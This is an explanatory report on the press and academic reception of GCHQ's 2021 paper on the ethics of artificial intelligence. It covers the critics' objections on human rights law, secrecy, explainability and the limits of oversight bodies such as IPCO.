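# Reception and criticism of GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics

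## What did GCHQ publish in 2021, and how did the press report it?

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the United Kingdom's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. It intercepts and analyses communications for the government, law enforcement and the armed forces, and runs the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their networks.

On 25 February 2021 GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security: The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of about forty pages on how it meant to use artificial intelligence (AI) and the principles it would follow. Journalists, academics and privacy campaigners have since asked whether the paper's commitments bind the agency, whether an organisation that works in secret can be open about AI at all, and how the software affects the privacy of people whose records the agency holds without suspecting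 them of anything. Few of them wrote about the paper directly. Much of the relevant material is criticism of intelligence agencies and AI in general, or evidence from later events.

### GCHQ after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of classified American and British documents. Some described Tempora, a GCHQ programme that tapped the fibre-optic cables carrying internet traffic through Britain. GCHQ could store the content of that traffic for about three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, and when) for about thirty. This is bulk data, which an agency collects or holds in large sets and which is mostly about people who are not under suspicion. Most of the British public and many politicians first heard of the programme from newspapers.

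Lawsuits followed, and then the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which wrote the agencies' bulk powers explicitly into law and gave judges a part in approving warrants. In September 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the older British regime for bulk interception had violated the rights to privacy and free expression because its safeguards were too weak, though the court did not hold that bulk interception is unlawful in itself. Its Grand Chamber was still considering the case when GCHQ published its paper.

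GCHQ writes in the 2021 paper that criminals, terrorists and hostile states learned to hide behind encryption and the dark web, that older methods of investigation were quickly becoming less effective, and that in 2016 the government explained the agencies' need for bulk powers in unprecedented detail. The paper does not name Snowden, and this account gives no sign that a leak came first. GCHQ also writes that public trust is essential to an intelligence agency in a democracy, and by 2021 it had spent two years trying to earn that trust on AI. In January 2019 Paul Killworth, its deputy director for strategic policy, spoke on the record at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, about what machine learning could do for intelligence work and the legal and ethical problems it brought. RUSI's *A New Generation of Intelligence* records the talk and describes open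 debate as crucial to public trust. Later that year GCHQ officials argued on about:intel, a European website for debate about surveillance, that the agency's AI had to be ethical and subject to effective oversight.

GCHQ also commissioned RUSI to study AI in national security. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva published the results in April 2020 after consulting the agencies, police, companies, lawyers, academics and civil society groups. The 2021 paper relies on that study and on a 2019 guide to AI ethics in the public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science. GCHQ is a strategic partner of the institute.

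### What the paper contains

Much of the 2021 paper is a primer. GCHQ retells the history of computing, from Carl Friedrich Gauss's mathematics in 1801 through Bletchley Park to the present, and explains machine learning using the example of software that sorts retina scans so that a doctor sees the sickest patients first. Four examples of what AI might do for national security appear between the chapters.

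The first example is cyber threats. Software could watch networks and devices for patterns of hostile activity, add what it finds to a dictionary of known malicious behaviour, and help trace an attack to its source. Against child sexual abuse, AI could look for signs of grooming in messages and chat rooms, follow one offender across several disguised accounts, search the dark web, and analyse seized or intercepted images so that human analysts see less of them. Against trafficking in drugs, weapons and people, it could map criminal networks, follow long chains of payments, and combine imagery, messages and sensor data to predict where an illegal cargo will arrive. The last example is disinformation from foreign states. GCHQ proposes using AI to help check facts against "trusted sources", detect deepfakes (fabricated video or audio), block automated accounts, and trace "troll farms" so that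 "online operations" could counteract them.

GCHQ describes nearly all of these uses as things AI "could" do. It does not state which of the systems already existed or which data they would run on. This matters because several of the examples would require software to examine a great deal of innocent material. For example, a program has to process the other messages in a chat room to find the grooming messages.

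GCHQ then sorts the ethical problems under four headings. The first, fairness, covers three problems. Training data may be skewed, so that a system works better for some groups (typically white men) than for others. Designers may build their own assumptions into the choice of what the software analyses. The results may also affect a particular group unreasonably, whatever the designers intended. As an example, GCHQ says that a system with an unacceptable goal, such as one built on unsupported assumptions about a target's ethnicity, may learn to achieve that goal very well. It promises to be able to show that it has taken measures to minimise bias and has checked its models' outputs for discrimination.

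Under empowerment, GCHQ says it expects to follow a model it calls augmented intelligence, in which software collects material from relevant sources and flags what looks significant, and a human analyst reviews it and decides what to do. It favours this model because it considers AI not yet good enough to make independent decisions from predictions about people's behaviour and motives. The requirement for a human decision applies to judgements about individuals, but not to everything GCHQ automates. GCHQ acknowledges that cyber defences often have to respond almost instantly, without waiting for a human to approve each measure.

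The discussion of transparency and accountability is mostly about "black box" AI systems, which reach conclusions in ways people cannot fully follow. GCHQ concedes that this problem is worse for an agency whose decisions affect privacy and national security, and that the techniques hardest to explain are often among the most powerful. It proposes testing to show that a method is valid and reliable, explainable AI tools "where appropriate", and displays that let non-technical users see margins of error. It also says a machine's conclusion about a person should be one part of a wider body of evidence. Because a model can become less accurate as the world changes, GCHQ says it will record a plan for each system's whole life.

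GCHQ's approach to privacy relies on two legal tests it already applies, necessity and proportionality. To be necessary, an activity must serve a valid intelligence requirement under one of the agency's statutory purposes, and there must be no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. Proportionality means weighing how intrusive each plan is against what it would yield, and keeping the interference to the minimum. GCHQ writes that it makes these assessments twice, once when it considers using operational data to train and test a system and again when it uses the system on operational data. Training a model on intercepted material is a use of that material, even if the model never goes into service. GCHQ also reports a disagreement among researchers without settling it. Some fear that machine analysis will have a chilling effect, or that several systems together will intrude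 more than each would alone, while others expect less intrusion because human analysts will read less personal data.

The paper's "next steps" are also four:

- an AI Ethical Code of Practice, consisting of an internal policy with standards for software developers and guidance on how to meet them
- training and education in AI and its ethics at every level of the agency
- a more diverse workforce, or in GCHQ's phrase the right "mix of minds", on the reasoning that a team drawn from one group is less likely to notice discrimination
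- stronger internal governance, covering a system from design to retirement, with a route for referring novel or difficult applications upwards

GCHQ gives no date for any of them. The code in particular was still being prepared, so in February 2021 the press could report only on a description of it.

### Who oversees the agency

GCHQ points to existing bodies for outside checks. A Secretary of State must authorise an interception warrant, and an independent Judicial Commissioner must then approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) audits how the agencies use their surveillance powers, with advice from a panel of technologists, and can inspect GCHQ's assessments of whether its AI is necessary and proportionate. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, examines GCHQ's operations, policy, spending and administration. Anyone who believes that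 the agency has unlawfully used covert techniques against them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a judicial body. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees compliance with data protection law. Inside the agency, an Ethics Counsellor has advised staff and told the board about concerns since 2014.

None of these bodies exists specifically to supervise AI, and GCHQ did not propose a new one. GCHQ presents them as its means of being transparent, but they mostly inspect its work on the public's behalf, and they do much of this in private.

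### The coverage

The first reports stayed close to what GCHQ had supplied. Faulconbridge (2021) wrote for Reuters on the evening before publication that Britain's cyber spies "have fully embraced" AI to find patterns in vast amounts of global data. That phrase is not in the paper, which refers more cautiously to "an increasing use of AI". Later in the article, Faulconbridge explained that GCHQ had used basic forms of AI such as translation for years and was now stepping up its use, which is probably more accurate than his opening. He quoted only the paper and GCHQ's director, Jeremy Fleming, and hardly discussed ethics, the subject named in the paper's subtitle.

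The National's *UK spy agency GCHQ accelerates AI use to tackle state-backed threats*, written for readers in the United Arab Emirates, followed the same lines and ended with the same quotation. The newspaper added a recent remark by Robert Hannigan, Fleming's predecessor, about Russian and Chinese false stories on vaccines. The remark gave the agency's case some topical support but contained no opinion of the paper. Paul, in *GCHQ Using AI to Fight child Abuse, Disinformation and Trafficking*, written for the technology site DIGIT, quoted Fleming's statement at length and mentioned the planned code of practice, but he too included no outside comment on the paper.

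Two trade publications did quote people outside the agency, both of them software executives who approved of the paper. Computer Weekly's *GCHQ sets out rules of the road for AI in cyber* mostly repeats the paper's examples and principles, then quotes Ken Miller, chief technology officer of the software firm Panintelligence, who called the publication a crucial step. Miller also said that everyone should understand when AI is in use and how it makes decisions, so that people can challenge those decisions. That is a demanding standard for a spy agency, since the people it watches are not supposed to know. He also recommended training models on data "without limitations". His meaning is unclear, but the advice is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to keep intrusion to a minimum. The article doesn't address either problem. Professional Security printed Fleming's statement, a list of the examples,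 and a comment from Adam Enterkin of the cyber security firm BlackBerry, who thought agencies such as GCHQ were right to turn to new technology because human security teams were exhausted.

The following week, Tech Monitor published a more searching report that dealt only with the disinformation example. It raised the practical objections that the large social media platforms already had their own tools for detecting false content, that Facebook did not allow security agencies to run such tools on its service, and that GCHQ might face legal challenges if it acted against accounts without the platforms. Its larger objection was about who decides what counts as disinformation. The term had no legal definition in Britain, and governments elsewhere, including those of Bahrain, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, had used it as cover for restricting speech. The worry had some practical basis, because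 The Times had already reported a GCHQ operation against anti-vaccine material that hostile states were said to be spreading.

Tech Monitor also quoted Trisha Meyer, who taught digital governance at a college of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. She drew a parallel with the bulk surveillance that Snowden had revealed, and asked what happens "if you get flagged as having posted harmful content" and then end up on a list. She also worried that automation would become another excuse for avoiding accountability. GCHQ's model of augmented intelligence partly addresses accountability, because a human remains responsible for the decision. It does much less to address her concern about lists, since the software in that model still flags people.

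Later coverage was more favourable. *How GCHQ proposes to implement and use ethical AI*, a longer feature in Computer Weekly, wrongly dated the paper to early March and quoted David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute. Leslie stressed the limits that legality, privacy and human rights place on the agencies. He warned that large systems work with more variables than people can follow, but thought that responsible use of AI was "the right direction". He had written the guide on which GCHQ drew, so he knew the subject well but was not a disinterested judge. The feature also overstated GCHQ's position by saying that ethical AI, free of historical bias, "ensures" fair outcomes. GCHQ had undertaken only to minimise bias and eliminate it where possible. In late March The Batch, an AI newsletter, ran a short, approving summary titled *On Her Majesty’s Secret Algorithm*, which included no outside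 comment.

The angriest response was an opinion column published on 2 March by RT, the Russian state outlet, titled *Why privacy-busting, law-breaking GCHQ’s pledges to protect the public using artificial intelligence* (2021). The columnist complained that mainstream outlets, especially the BBC, had repeated GCHQ's claims without criticism or balance. RT had an obvious interest in discrediting a British plan to counter foreign state disinformation, and some of the column is insinuation. It also overstates the 2018 judgment, treating a ruling about weak safeguards as one that mass surveillance is unlawful. Still, the complaint about the press is fair for the reports by Reuters, The National and DIGIT, and nearly fair for the trade press, which sought comment only from people who make software, though it is unfair to Tech Monitor. The columnist also noticed that GCHQ had paid for the RUSI research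 it used to support part of its case for AI. GCHQ had disclosed this in the paper, but the news reports left it out.

Academics responded later than reporters and read the paper more closely. On about:intel, Daragh Murray and Pete Fussey welcomed GCHQ's openness but objected that it had chosen a vague ethical approach over one grounded in human rights law.

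## Was the paper a set of commitments or public relations?

Fleming called GCHQ's paper "our plan and commitment" to the ethical use of AI in a statement that Computer Weekly quoted, but he wrote in his foreword that it "can only hope to begin a conversation". Only the first description gives readers something to hold the agency to. Murray and Fussey joined the conversation but asked for something firmer.

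### Murray and Fussey's objections

*GCHQ's ethical approach to AI* (Murray and Fussey, 2021) is the fullest direct criticism of GCHQ's paper. It appeared on 5 March, eight days after the paper came out. Murray taught at the University of Essex's law school and human rights centre. Fussey studies surveillance and had led an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials. They called the paper "hugely significant" as a deliberate move towards public engagement, and presented their concerns as a reply to GCHQ's invitation to debate.

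They first object that ethics is not a system of governance. They argue that it can help people think about AI but does not establish a shared understanding of harm or a procedure for finding and dealing with it. Without agreed meanings, an organisation's values can shape its ethical standards. Their main example is GCHQ's account of fairness as "that sense of equity and reasonableness we all know when we experience it". GCHQ admits that most people would struggle to define this perfectly, and recommends that each project document what fairness "might look like". The people building a system could therefore end up writing the standard for judging it.

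They have the same complaint about two of the sources of trouble GCHQ lists, "questionable technical design" and "unintended negative consequences". GCHQ uses the first to mean that designers have not fully resolved risks of bias and safety, and the second to mean that developers failed to foresee or tackle a harm. Neither definition helps a developer decide how much risk is too much, or which effects count as harms.

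Murray and Fussey think human rights law can supply what is missing. It sets out particular rights, courts have spent decades working out what those rights cover, and it has procedures for deciding whether an interference with one of them is lawful. It also places obligations on states, from the design of a system through to its use, and offers a remedy to people whose rights the state violates. A developer would therefore ask which rights a tool affects and whether it violates any of them, instead of trying to define fairness. They propose a human rights impact assessment, which examines a tool's likely effects on the full range of rights and can end in a decision not to deploy it. Both men had a stake in this approach. Murray had co-written earlier work that the argument relies on, and Fussey was research director of a large academic project on human rights and technology. They don't want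 to exclude ethics, and they accept that human rights law lacks some of the answers.

Murray and Fussey's other main objection is to how GCHQ tests whether an intrusion is necessary. The European Convention on Human Rights permits a state to interfere with privacy only where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as national security. Applying that test means weighing a measure's usefulness against the harm it does to rights and to democratic principles. On page 31 of its paper, GCHQ asks only whether there is a valid intelligence requirement and whether the agency could reasonably get the information another way. Murray and Fussey worry that this amounts to "necessary to achieve the aim", a narrow reading that researchers had already documented in police surveillance.

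They mention a tool for identifying members of a terrorist organisation. An example with invented numbers shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose the organisation recruits at political demonstrations, and the software reads the messages of everyone who attends them. A million people have attended, of whom 20 are recruits. The software finds all 20 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. No other method could find the recruits, so the tool passes the test on page 31. But analysts now have a list of about 1,020 people, about 1,000 of them innocent, and anyone who suspects that the programme exists has a reason to avoid demonstrations. For these reasons, a democracy might have to go without the information.

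The false alarms in this example are realistic. The Economist's *Spy agencies have big hopes for AI* (2021), published the same week, explained that terrorists are so rare that even a well-designed system could send many spies after innocent people. Murray and Fussey ask whether GCHQ has robust evidence, case by case, that a tool is useful, though they do not discuss false alarms. They also ask whether the agency assesses effects on all rights or only on privacy.

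### What the text of the paper supports

GCHQ gives human rights more attention than this criticism might suggest. It calls the right to a private life a fundamental human right, and says British law builds human rights considerations into all investigatory powers, even where human rights instruments do not technically apply. On page 18 it explains that an interception warrant must serve "a legitimate aim in a democratic society", and the need for it must outweigh the effect on people's "privacy or other rights".

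These passages answer only part of the objection. Page 18 is about warrants for interception, whereas page 31, which explains how GCHQ assesses AI, does not mention the "other rights". The reference to a democratic society on page 18 is also weaker than it looks. The Convention requires the measure to be necessary in a democratic society, but GCHQ applies the phrase to the aim. National security is a legitimate aim in any democracy, so the test in that form excludes very little. Murray and Fussey were generous to credit GCHQ with highlighting a test that the paper never names.

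On the other hand, GCHQ does weigh harm against benefit. It does so under proportionality, which it describes as a "justifiable case-by-case balance", and the surveillance of demonstrators might well fail at that stage. British courts also divide the question into steps. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, summarise the UK Supreme Court's test, which requires:

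- an objective important enough to justify infringing a right
- a rational connection between the intrusion and that objective
- no less intrusive means of achieving it
- a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

A narrow test of necessity does little damage if a broad test of balance follows it, but GCHQ's test of balance on page 31 is not very broad. In a passage about privacy, GCHQ weighs the value of the information against the "intrusiveness" of the plan. That calculation could easily leave out people's fear of attending a protest, or the stigma on a religious group whose members the software flags too often, so this part of Murray and Fussey's criticism seems right.

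Murray and Fussey's own remedy, the democratic society test, is less precise than they would like. Courts developed the test by judging measures after the event, and they concede that turning those judgments into guidance for people planning a measure is "far from straightforward". An engineer choosing a model may find "necessary in a democratic society" no easier to apply than "fair". But a court or tribunal can eventually rule on whether GCHQ met a legal standard, whereas under the 2021 paper GCHQ largely judges its own fairness.

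### Discrimination and the law

Murray and Fussey also complain that GCHQ treats discrimination mainly as an ethical problem when it is a legal one. They do not mention that Parliament has exempted GCHQ from much of the relevant domestic law.

Section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination by bodies that provide services to the public or exercise public functions. *Equality Act 2010, Schedule 3* (2010) exempts GCHQ, the Security Service (MI5) and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) from that section. The Act also requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Government Equalities Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Equality Act 2010 (Specific Duties) Regulations 2011* (2011) explains that this duty falls on the authorities listed in Schedule 19. *Schedule 19 Public authorities* (2023) covers government departments "other than"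 the three agencies. The duty also extends to unlisted bodies that exercise public functions, but *Schedule 18 Public sector equality duty* exempts GCHQ from that extension.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody could bring that claim against GCHQ. The agency is still bound by the Human Rights Act, which includes the Convention's ban on discrimination in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. But a person has to suspect that GCHQ's software has singled them out before they can complain.

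GCHQ names four statutes that govern its work, and the Equality Act is not among them. The paper also doesn't mention GCHQ's exemptions from that act. GCHQ deserves some credit for making promises on bias that part of the law does not require. If it breaks them, though, people largely lack the remedies they would have against a police force or a council.

Surveillance law does not fill the gap, because the Investigatory Powers Act contains no restrictions or safeguards specific to AI, as RUSI pointed out in its 2019 commentary. GCHQ presents this as an advantage, saying that a "technology neutral" law can set firm principles and still adapt to new methods. Campaigners still disagree with that approach across government. Privacy International (2025) told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that for nearly a decade the government had missed many chances to give AI tools a legal basis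 while continuing to deploy them. Both it and Big Brother Watch gave the committee oral evidence that October for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Their complaint is about British AI policy in general, not GCHQ's paper.

### Who could check the promises?

Murray had put the case against ethical frameworks more bluntly in the Guardian's *AI could have profound effect on way GCHQ works, says director*, which appeared shortly before the paper. Such frameworks are "notoriously imprecise", he told the newspaper, and "do not establish concrete obligations". He had seen the same difficulty across the technology industry, and said that the problem for agencies such as GCHQ was that it was unclear what was ruled in and what was ruled out. Given the timing, his remarks work better as a prediction about GCHQ's paper than as a verdict on it. The paper's main promises give a mixed result:

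| What GCHQ undertook to do | Who could check |
|---|---|
| Explain publicly how and why it uses AI | Anyone, although GCHQ decides what to withhold as a "genuine" secret |
| Support the statutory review of the Investigatory Powers Act | Anyone who follows the review |
| Build a workforce that reflects the nation | Anyone, if GCHQ publishes the figures; it promises only to monitor them |
| Write an AI Ethical Code of Practice | Anyone, if GCHQ publishes it; the paper describes an internal policy and does not promise publication |
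| Assess necessity and proportionality before training software on operational data, and again before using it on such data | IPCO |
| Record a plan for each system's whole life | Probably IPCO, if its inspectors ask |
| Check models' outputs for discrimination | Perhaps IPCO; GCHQ will "be able to demonstrate" this, but does not name the audience |
| Use explainable AI "where appropriate" | Nobody, since GCHQ decides when it is appropriate |
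| "Build fairness into everything we do" | Nobody, since no particular result would count as a failure |

Murray's remark is too sweeping when applied to the assessments of necessity and proportionality. GCHQ takes on a concrete obligation to make them at two definite points and to let an outside body audit them. However, GCHQ itself describes these assessments as "already integral" to its work, so the firmest commitment in the paper describes existing practice. The public can check very little for itself, and most of what it can check concerns what GCHQ chooses to publish.

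He was more accurate about what is ruled in and out. GCHQ does not name any application of AI that it will never build. The nearest thing to a prohibition is its position that software should not make independent decisions about individuals. But GCHQ writes only that it expects its approach to "resemble" augmented intelligence, and its reason is that AI is "not yet sophisticated enough". That reason is based on the technology of 2021 and gets weaker as software improves. The limit also never covered cyber defence. According to The Independent's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* (2026), GCHQ's present director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for national cyber defence at machine speed using "agentic" AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The blueprint is consistent with the 2021 paper, which shows how much freedom the paper left GCHQ.

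### The charge of public relations

Critics of technology companies use "ethics washing" to mean adopting ethical language to look responsible and avoid binding rules. No academic seems to have applied the term to GCHQ's paper in print. Murray and Fussey came closest when they referred readers to work on "ethics as an escape from regulation", but they then proposed holding workshops on AI with IPCO, as they already had on other subjects. Blanchard and Taddeo treat the paper largely as evidence of what agencies plan to do. To support having ethical principles alongside law and oversight, they also quote an earlier speech in which Fleming said that an action must be right as well as legal. *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’* (Bellaby, 2024) is much harsher, but about intelligence agencies in general. It argues that secrecy undermines the usual proposals for making AI transparent.

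The columnist at RT, the Russian state-funded broadcaster, made the sharpest attack, suggesting that GCHQ describes its AI as a response to foreign manipulation to justify acquiring its own means of manipulation. The columnist cited no evidence of this motive from the paper. RT had a direct interest, because the Guardian had just reported GCHQ's view that AI could help trace fake news and faked images that typically came from Russia.

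The columnist made a reasonable point that GCHQ's choice of "trusted sources" could put lawful but unconventional opinions under suspicion, which is close to Tech Monitor's worry about who defines disinformation. But the column wrongly suggests that the mainstream press offered no criticism. The Guardian had quoted Murray's objection almost a week earlier. It also reported that GCHQ would not say exactly how it used AI or which data it analysed, and that the agency was trying to placate critics of bulk surveillance.

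GCHQ hardly hid that purpose, since it presents the paper as part of its commitment to openness. Winning trust is a kind of public relations, and it isn't improper if the promises are good. The Economist thought GCHQ's promises were better than the American equivalent. It contrasted the agency's attention to bias and its promise to be open about margins of error with the "more vaguely" worded pledge of American spies to respect "human dignity, rights, and freedoms". The praise is modest, but The Economist has no evident connection to GCHQ.

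Much of the other support came from people with closer ties to GCHQ. Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, told Computer Weekly that the agencies would need data-driven tools to understand and combat threats, because all sides were already using them. His remark about "the right direction" referred to the responsible use of such tools, not to the paper. GCHQ relied on his guide, supported the creation of the institute in 2015 and sponsors work through it. Blanchard and Taddeo also held posts there.

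GCHQ commissioned and funded the RUSI study, which Babuta and colleagues describe as independent. GCHQ then cited it as an "independent evidence base" for its thinking. Babuta was also the expert who explained the advantages of AI to the Guardian. Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'* lists GCHQ's citation of the study as an example of a researcher's impact on public policy, so the citation benefited the academics as well as the agency.

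Approval from people who helped to shape GCHQ's approach is weaker evidence than approval from people who had no part in it. Their involvement does not suggest that they gave dishonest opinions. Few people know both AI ethics and intelligence work, and an agency that wants good advice has to ask some of them.

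## Can a secret agency be open about its use of AI?

Outsiders can check few of GCHQ's promises, so it matters how open the agency is. GCHQ lists transparency among its ethical principles, but the word can mean three things. An agency can tell the public which AI systems it has and what they are for. It can let inspectors with security clearance examine those systems. Or it can make sure someone can explain why a system produced a particular result. An agency can do any one of these without the others. For example, GCHQ could be able to explain a program's results without ever revealing that the program exists.

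In its 2021 paper, GCHQ promises to explain to the public "how and why" it uses AI, apart from its "genuine secrets". For inspectors, it offers assessments that IPCO can audit. For the AI's results, it relies mainly on testing and explainable AI (techniques for showing how a model reached a result).

The promise to the public is the weakest. It needs some limit, because a trafficker who knew which payment patterns the software looks for could avoid them. That is a good reason to hide the details of a system, but a poor one to hide the fact that GCHQ uses AI to analyse payments. GCHQ does not explain which information between these two extremes needs to be secret. Critics also asked for some information that was not operational. Murray and Fussey, for instance, wanted more detail on the necessity test, which GCHQ could give without mentioning a target.

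### Secrecy and the black box

Ross Bellaby, who writes on the ethics of intelligence, argues that secrecy and AI each make the other harder to control. Bellaby starts with the people whose data an agency analyses. Someone refused a bank loan knows it and can complain, but someone whom an intelligence agency's software has labelled a possible extremist usually doesn't know, and so cannot correct a mistake or challenge the method that produced the label.

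Agency staff do know, but Bellaby thinks they are unlikely to object, because closed organisations cut their members off from outside opinion and colleagues come to treat criticism as betrayal. He thinks isolation has this effect by itself, without anyone meaning harm.

Software that nobody can follow makes both problems worse. An official who doubts an analyst's report can ask for reasons, but may have no way to check how a neural network reached its result. Bellaby gives the example of a program that identified curtains in pictures by looking first for a bed, because most of the curtains in its training images hung in bedrooms. Researchers discovered this by studying the program. Bellaby argues that staff in a closed agency may instead trust a result because it came from mathematics. If that result leads to more surveillance of one group, the agency collects more data about the group, and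 the next result appears to confirm the first.

Bellaby's point about the people affected is hard to dispute, but his point about staff has weaker support. It relies on general psychology about how people excuse harm and on a US Senate report about the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, a very different setting from a team of data scientists in Cheltenham. GCHQ writes that it fosters "a culture of challenge", but outsiders can't tell how often staff challenge anything or what happens when they do.

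Bellaby accepts that agencies need secrecy to do their work, and he does not call for complete transparency. He wants explicit rules about whose data they collect, less analysis that judges people by characteristics such as race or religion, and a way to tell people afterwards how an agency used their data. He cites GCHQ's paper for its aims and principles but does not review it.

In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner, Brian Leveson, writes that people in Britain may already be told of an error afterwards, in rare cases where it has caused them significant harm. None of the errors that the intelligence agencies reported for 2024 was serious enough to qualify. A person whose data GCHQ analysed lawfully would not qualify either, even if the software's conclusion was wrong.

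Ronja Kniep had made a related argument five years earlier in *Another layer of opacity* (2019), an article for about:intel. She drew on the scholar Jenna Burrell's idea that algorithms can be opaque for separate reasons, and looked for a remedy for each. Organisations keep secrets, which Kniep would address through political debate. Few people understand surveillance technology, and overseers often do not, so they need more technical expertise. Machine learning adds a further layer, because an algorithm that changes its own logic as it learns can puzzle even its designers. Kniep hoped that explainable AI would help with this, but doubted that even skilled experts could solve it by auditing code. She thought it reasonable for agencies not to use such tools at all in some areas. Her account is more practical than Bellaby's because it makes clear that publishing more would not help an inspector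 who cannot understand the software.

Kniep also asked GCHQ how it would meaningfully explain why its algorithms had chosen a certain communications link for surveillance. The 2021 paper only partly answers this question. Testing can show that a method is right 95 times in 100, but not whether it is right in a particular case. GCHQ's further safeguard, that a machine's conclusion should be one part of a wider body of evidence, applies to conclusions about individuals, but an agency may choose a link before it has any individual in mind.

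Even a good explanation may not be enough. Kniep describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that trained software on the phone data of a few known terrorist couriers and then ran it on data from 55 million people in Pakistan. The software picked out Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Like a courier, he travelled a lot and communicated securely. Those similarities explain the result quite well, but they don't justify treating him as a suspect.

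### What the overseers have reported

GCHQ replies to this kind of criticism that inspectors can see what the public can't. This is sensible, because an inspector with clearance can read the classified file, question the developers and object without alerting a target. Bellaby's claim that secrecy prevents external review of an agency's AI is too strong for a country with a body like IPCO, which he does not discuss. But the inspectors need full access, enough expertise and enough time, and the public needs some account of what they found.

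Access has mostly been good, but Leveson reports that in 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to give him certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. His summary does not connect the dispute with AI, but the Foreign Secretary is also the minister responsible for GCHQ.

The inspectors seem to have started late in building expertise on AI. In March 2025, four years after GCHQ's paper, IPCO (2025) published a statement of its interest in AI. It wanted to understand whether AI would let authorities investigate more people, and how AI might change the intrusion on those people and on bystanders. It planned to ask about this during inspections, which suggests that it was still finding out what the agencies had. Its inspectors may well have audited GCHQ's assessments before then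 under their ordinary powers, but an inspector can approve an assessment, which is a written justification, without learning much about the software.

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel went further in April 2025 with its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a set of questions to ask about a model from its conception to the use of its results. They include:

- Why is AI more suitable than a simpler program that follows fixed rules?
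- Could the developers use less data, or less sensitive data, without spoiling the model?
- Can people understand the results, and can staff realistically inspect them, or do they arrive too fast?
- Do one model's results become another model's training data with no human in between?

These questions are more searching than anything in GCHQ's paper. The one about speed is especially useful, because GCHQ's model of augmented intelligence depends on an analyst having time to think about what the software flags. However, the panel writes that the aid is neither the legal test of proportionality nor IPCO policy. The panel only advises, and IPCO says that the panel's advice cannot constrain the Judicial Commissioners and that much of it is too sensitive to publish.

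The aid builds on a 2023 framework by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Janjeva and Oswald also co-wrote, with a third author, the RUSI study that GCHQ commissioned. So the same few experts have influenced both GCHQ's approach to AI and the questions its inspectors might ask about it, though this overlap doesn't make the questions easy.

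Time and money may be the bigger problem. Leveson describes the growing use of AI as a new challenge that has arrived while IPCO's resources have shrunk. IPCO oversees some 600 public authorities, and its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. It warns that further cuts could mean less frequent or shallower inspections, though any public body that wants money has a reason to stress its burdens.

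Leveson includes AI in his public summary of the main issues of 2024. He says there that IPCO has defined its interest in AI and that inspectors now use a framework to identify relevant cases, but he gives no verdict on any agency's AI. He also dropped the separate chapters on each organisation, including GCHQ, to make the report shorter and quicker to publish, though he insists that inspections are as rigorous as before. He told the prime minister that this time he had no need to send a separate letter about matters too sensitive to print, which suggests he was not holding back a serious finding about AI.

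The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies for Parliament, has had other priorities. For the period from July 2023 to March 2025, its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) lists reports on China and international partnerships, and inquiries on Iran and cloud technologies, but none specifically about AI. The committee also complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its resourcing and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of action.

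Overseers in two allied countries have published conclusions about AI in secret agencies. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (2024) reported on a preliminary inquiry into six agencies and decided that their current uses of AI and their safeguards gave no reason to inquire further. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security published *Review report of the agencies use of AI*, the public version of a classified review. The inspector-general found that the agencies' documents needed improvement, especially in describing risks, and that the agencies were filling some of the gaps. The British public would learn more from a few sentences like these about GCHQ, however undramatic, than from a list of good questions.

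### GCHQ's own statements since 2019

GCHQ spoke about AI early by historical standards. Kniep pointed out that public debate had usually come a decade or two after a new form of surveillance. Echelon, a satellite interception system from the 1970s, received political attention from the European Commission only in 2000. She thought agencies were more open about AI partly because they depended on companies and universities for expertise. This dependence may keep them open for longer than a commitment to accountability would.

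GCHQ's early statements were stricter about explaining AI than its later ones. Cavan and Killworth (2019), in *GCHQ embraces AI, but not as a black box*, expected the agency to control AI that learns independently as a black box, "however analytically powerful that might be". If software decided which seized media an analyst should look at first, for example, they wanted to be able to explain the mathematics and data behind the ranking and justify the outcome as ethical and reasonable. Sixteen months later, in the 2021 paper, GCHQ promised testing, with explainable AI only "where appropriate". This was probably more realistic about the technology, but it was also a retreat, and GCHQ did not draw attention to it.

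Neither document contains much about systems in use, so Kniep had to rely on other material. This included Snowden's documents, which showed that GCHQ and the National Security Agency had worked together to improve their language software from the early 2000s. She also quotes a 2011 memo, which is more informative than the 2021 paper about how well the technology worked inside the agency. In it, a GCHQ researcher admitted that highly accurate algorithms of one common type "had surprisingly little impact in GCHQ".

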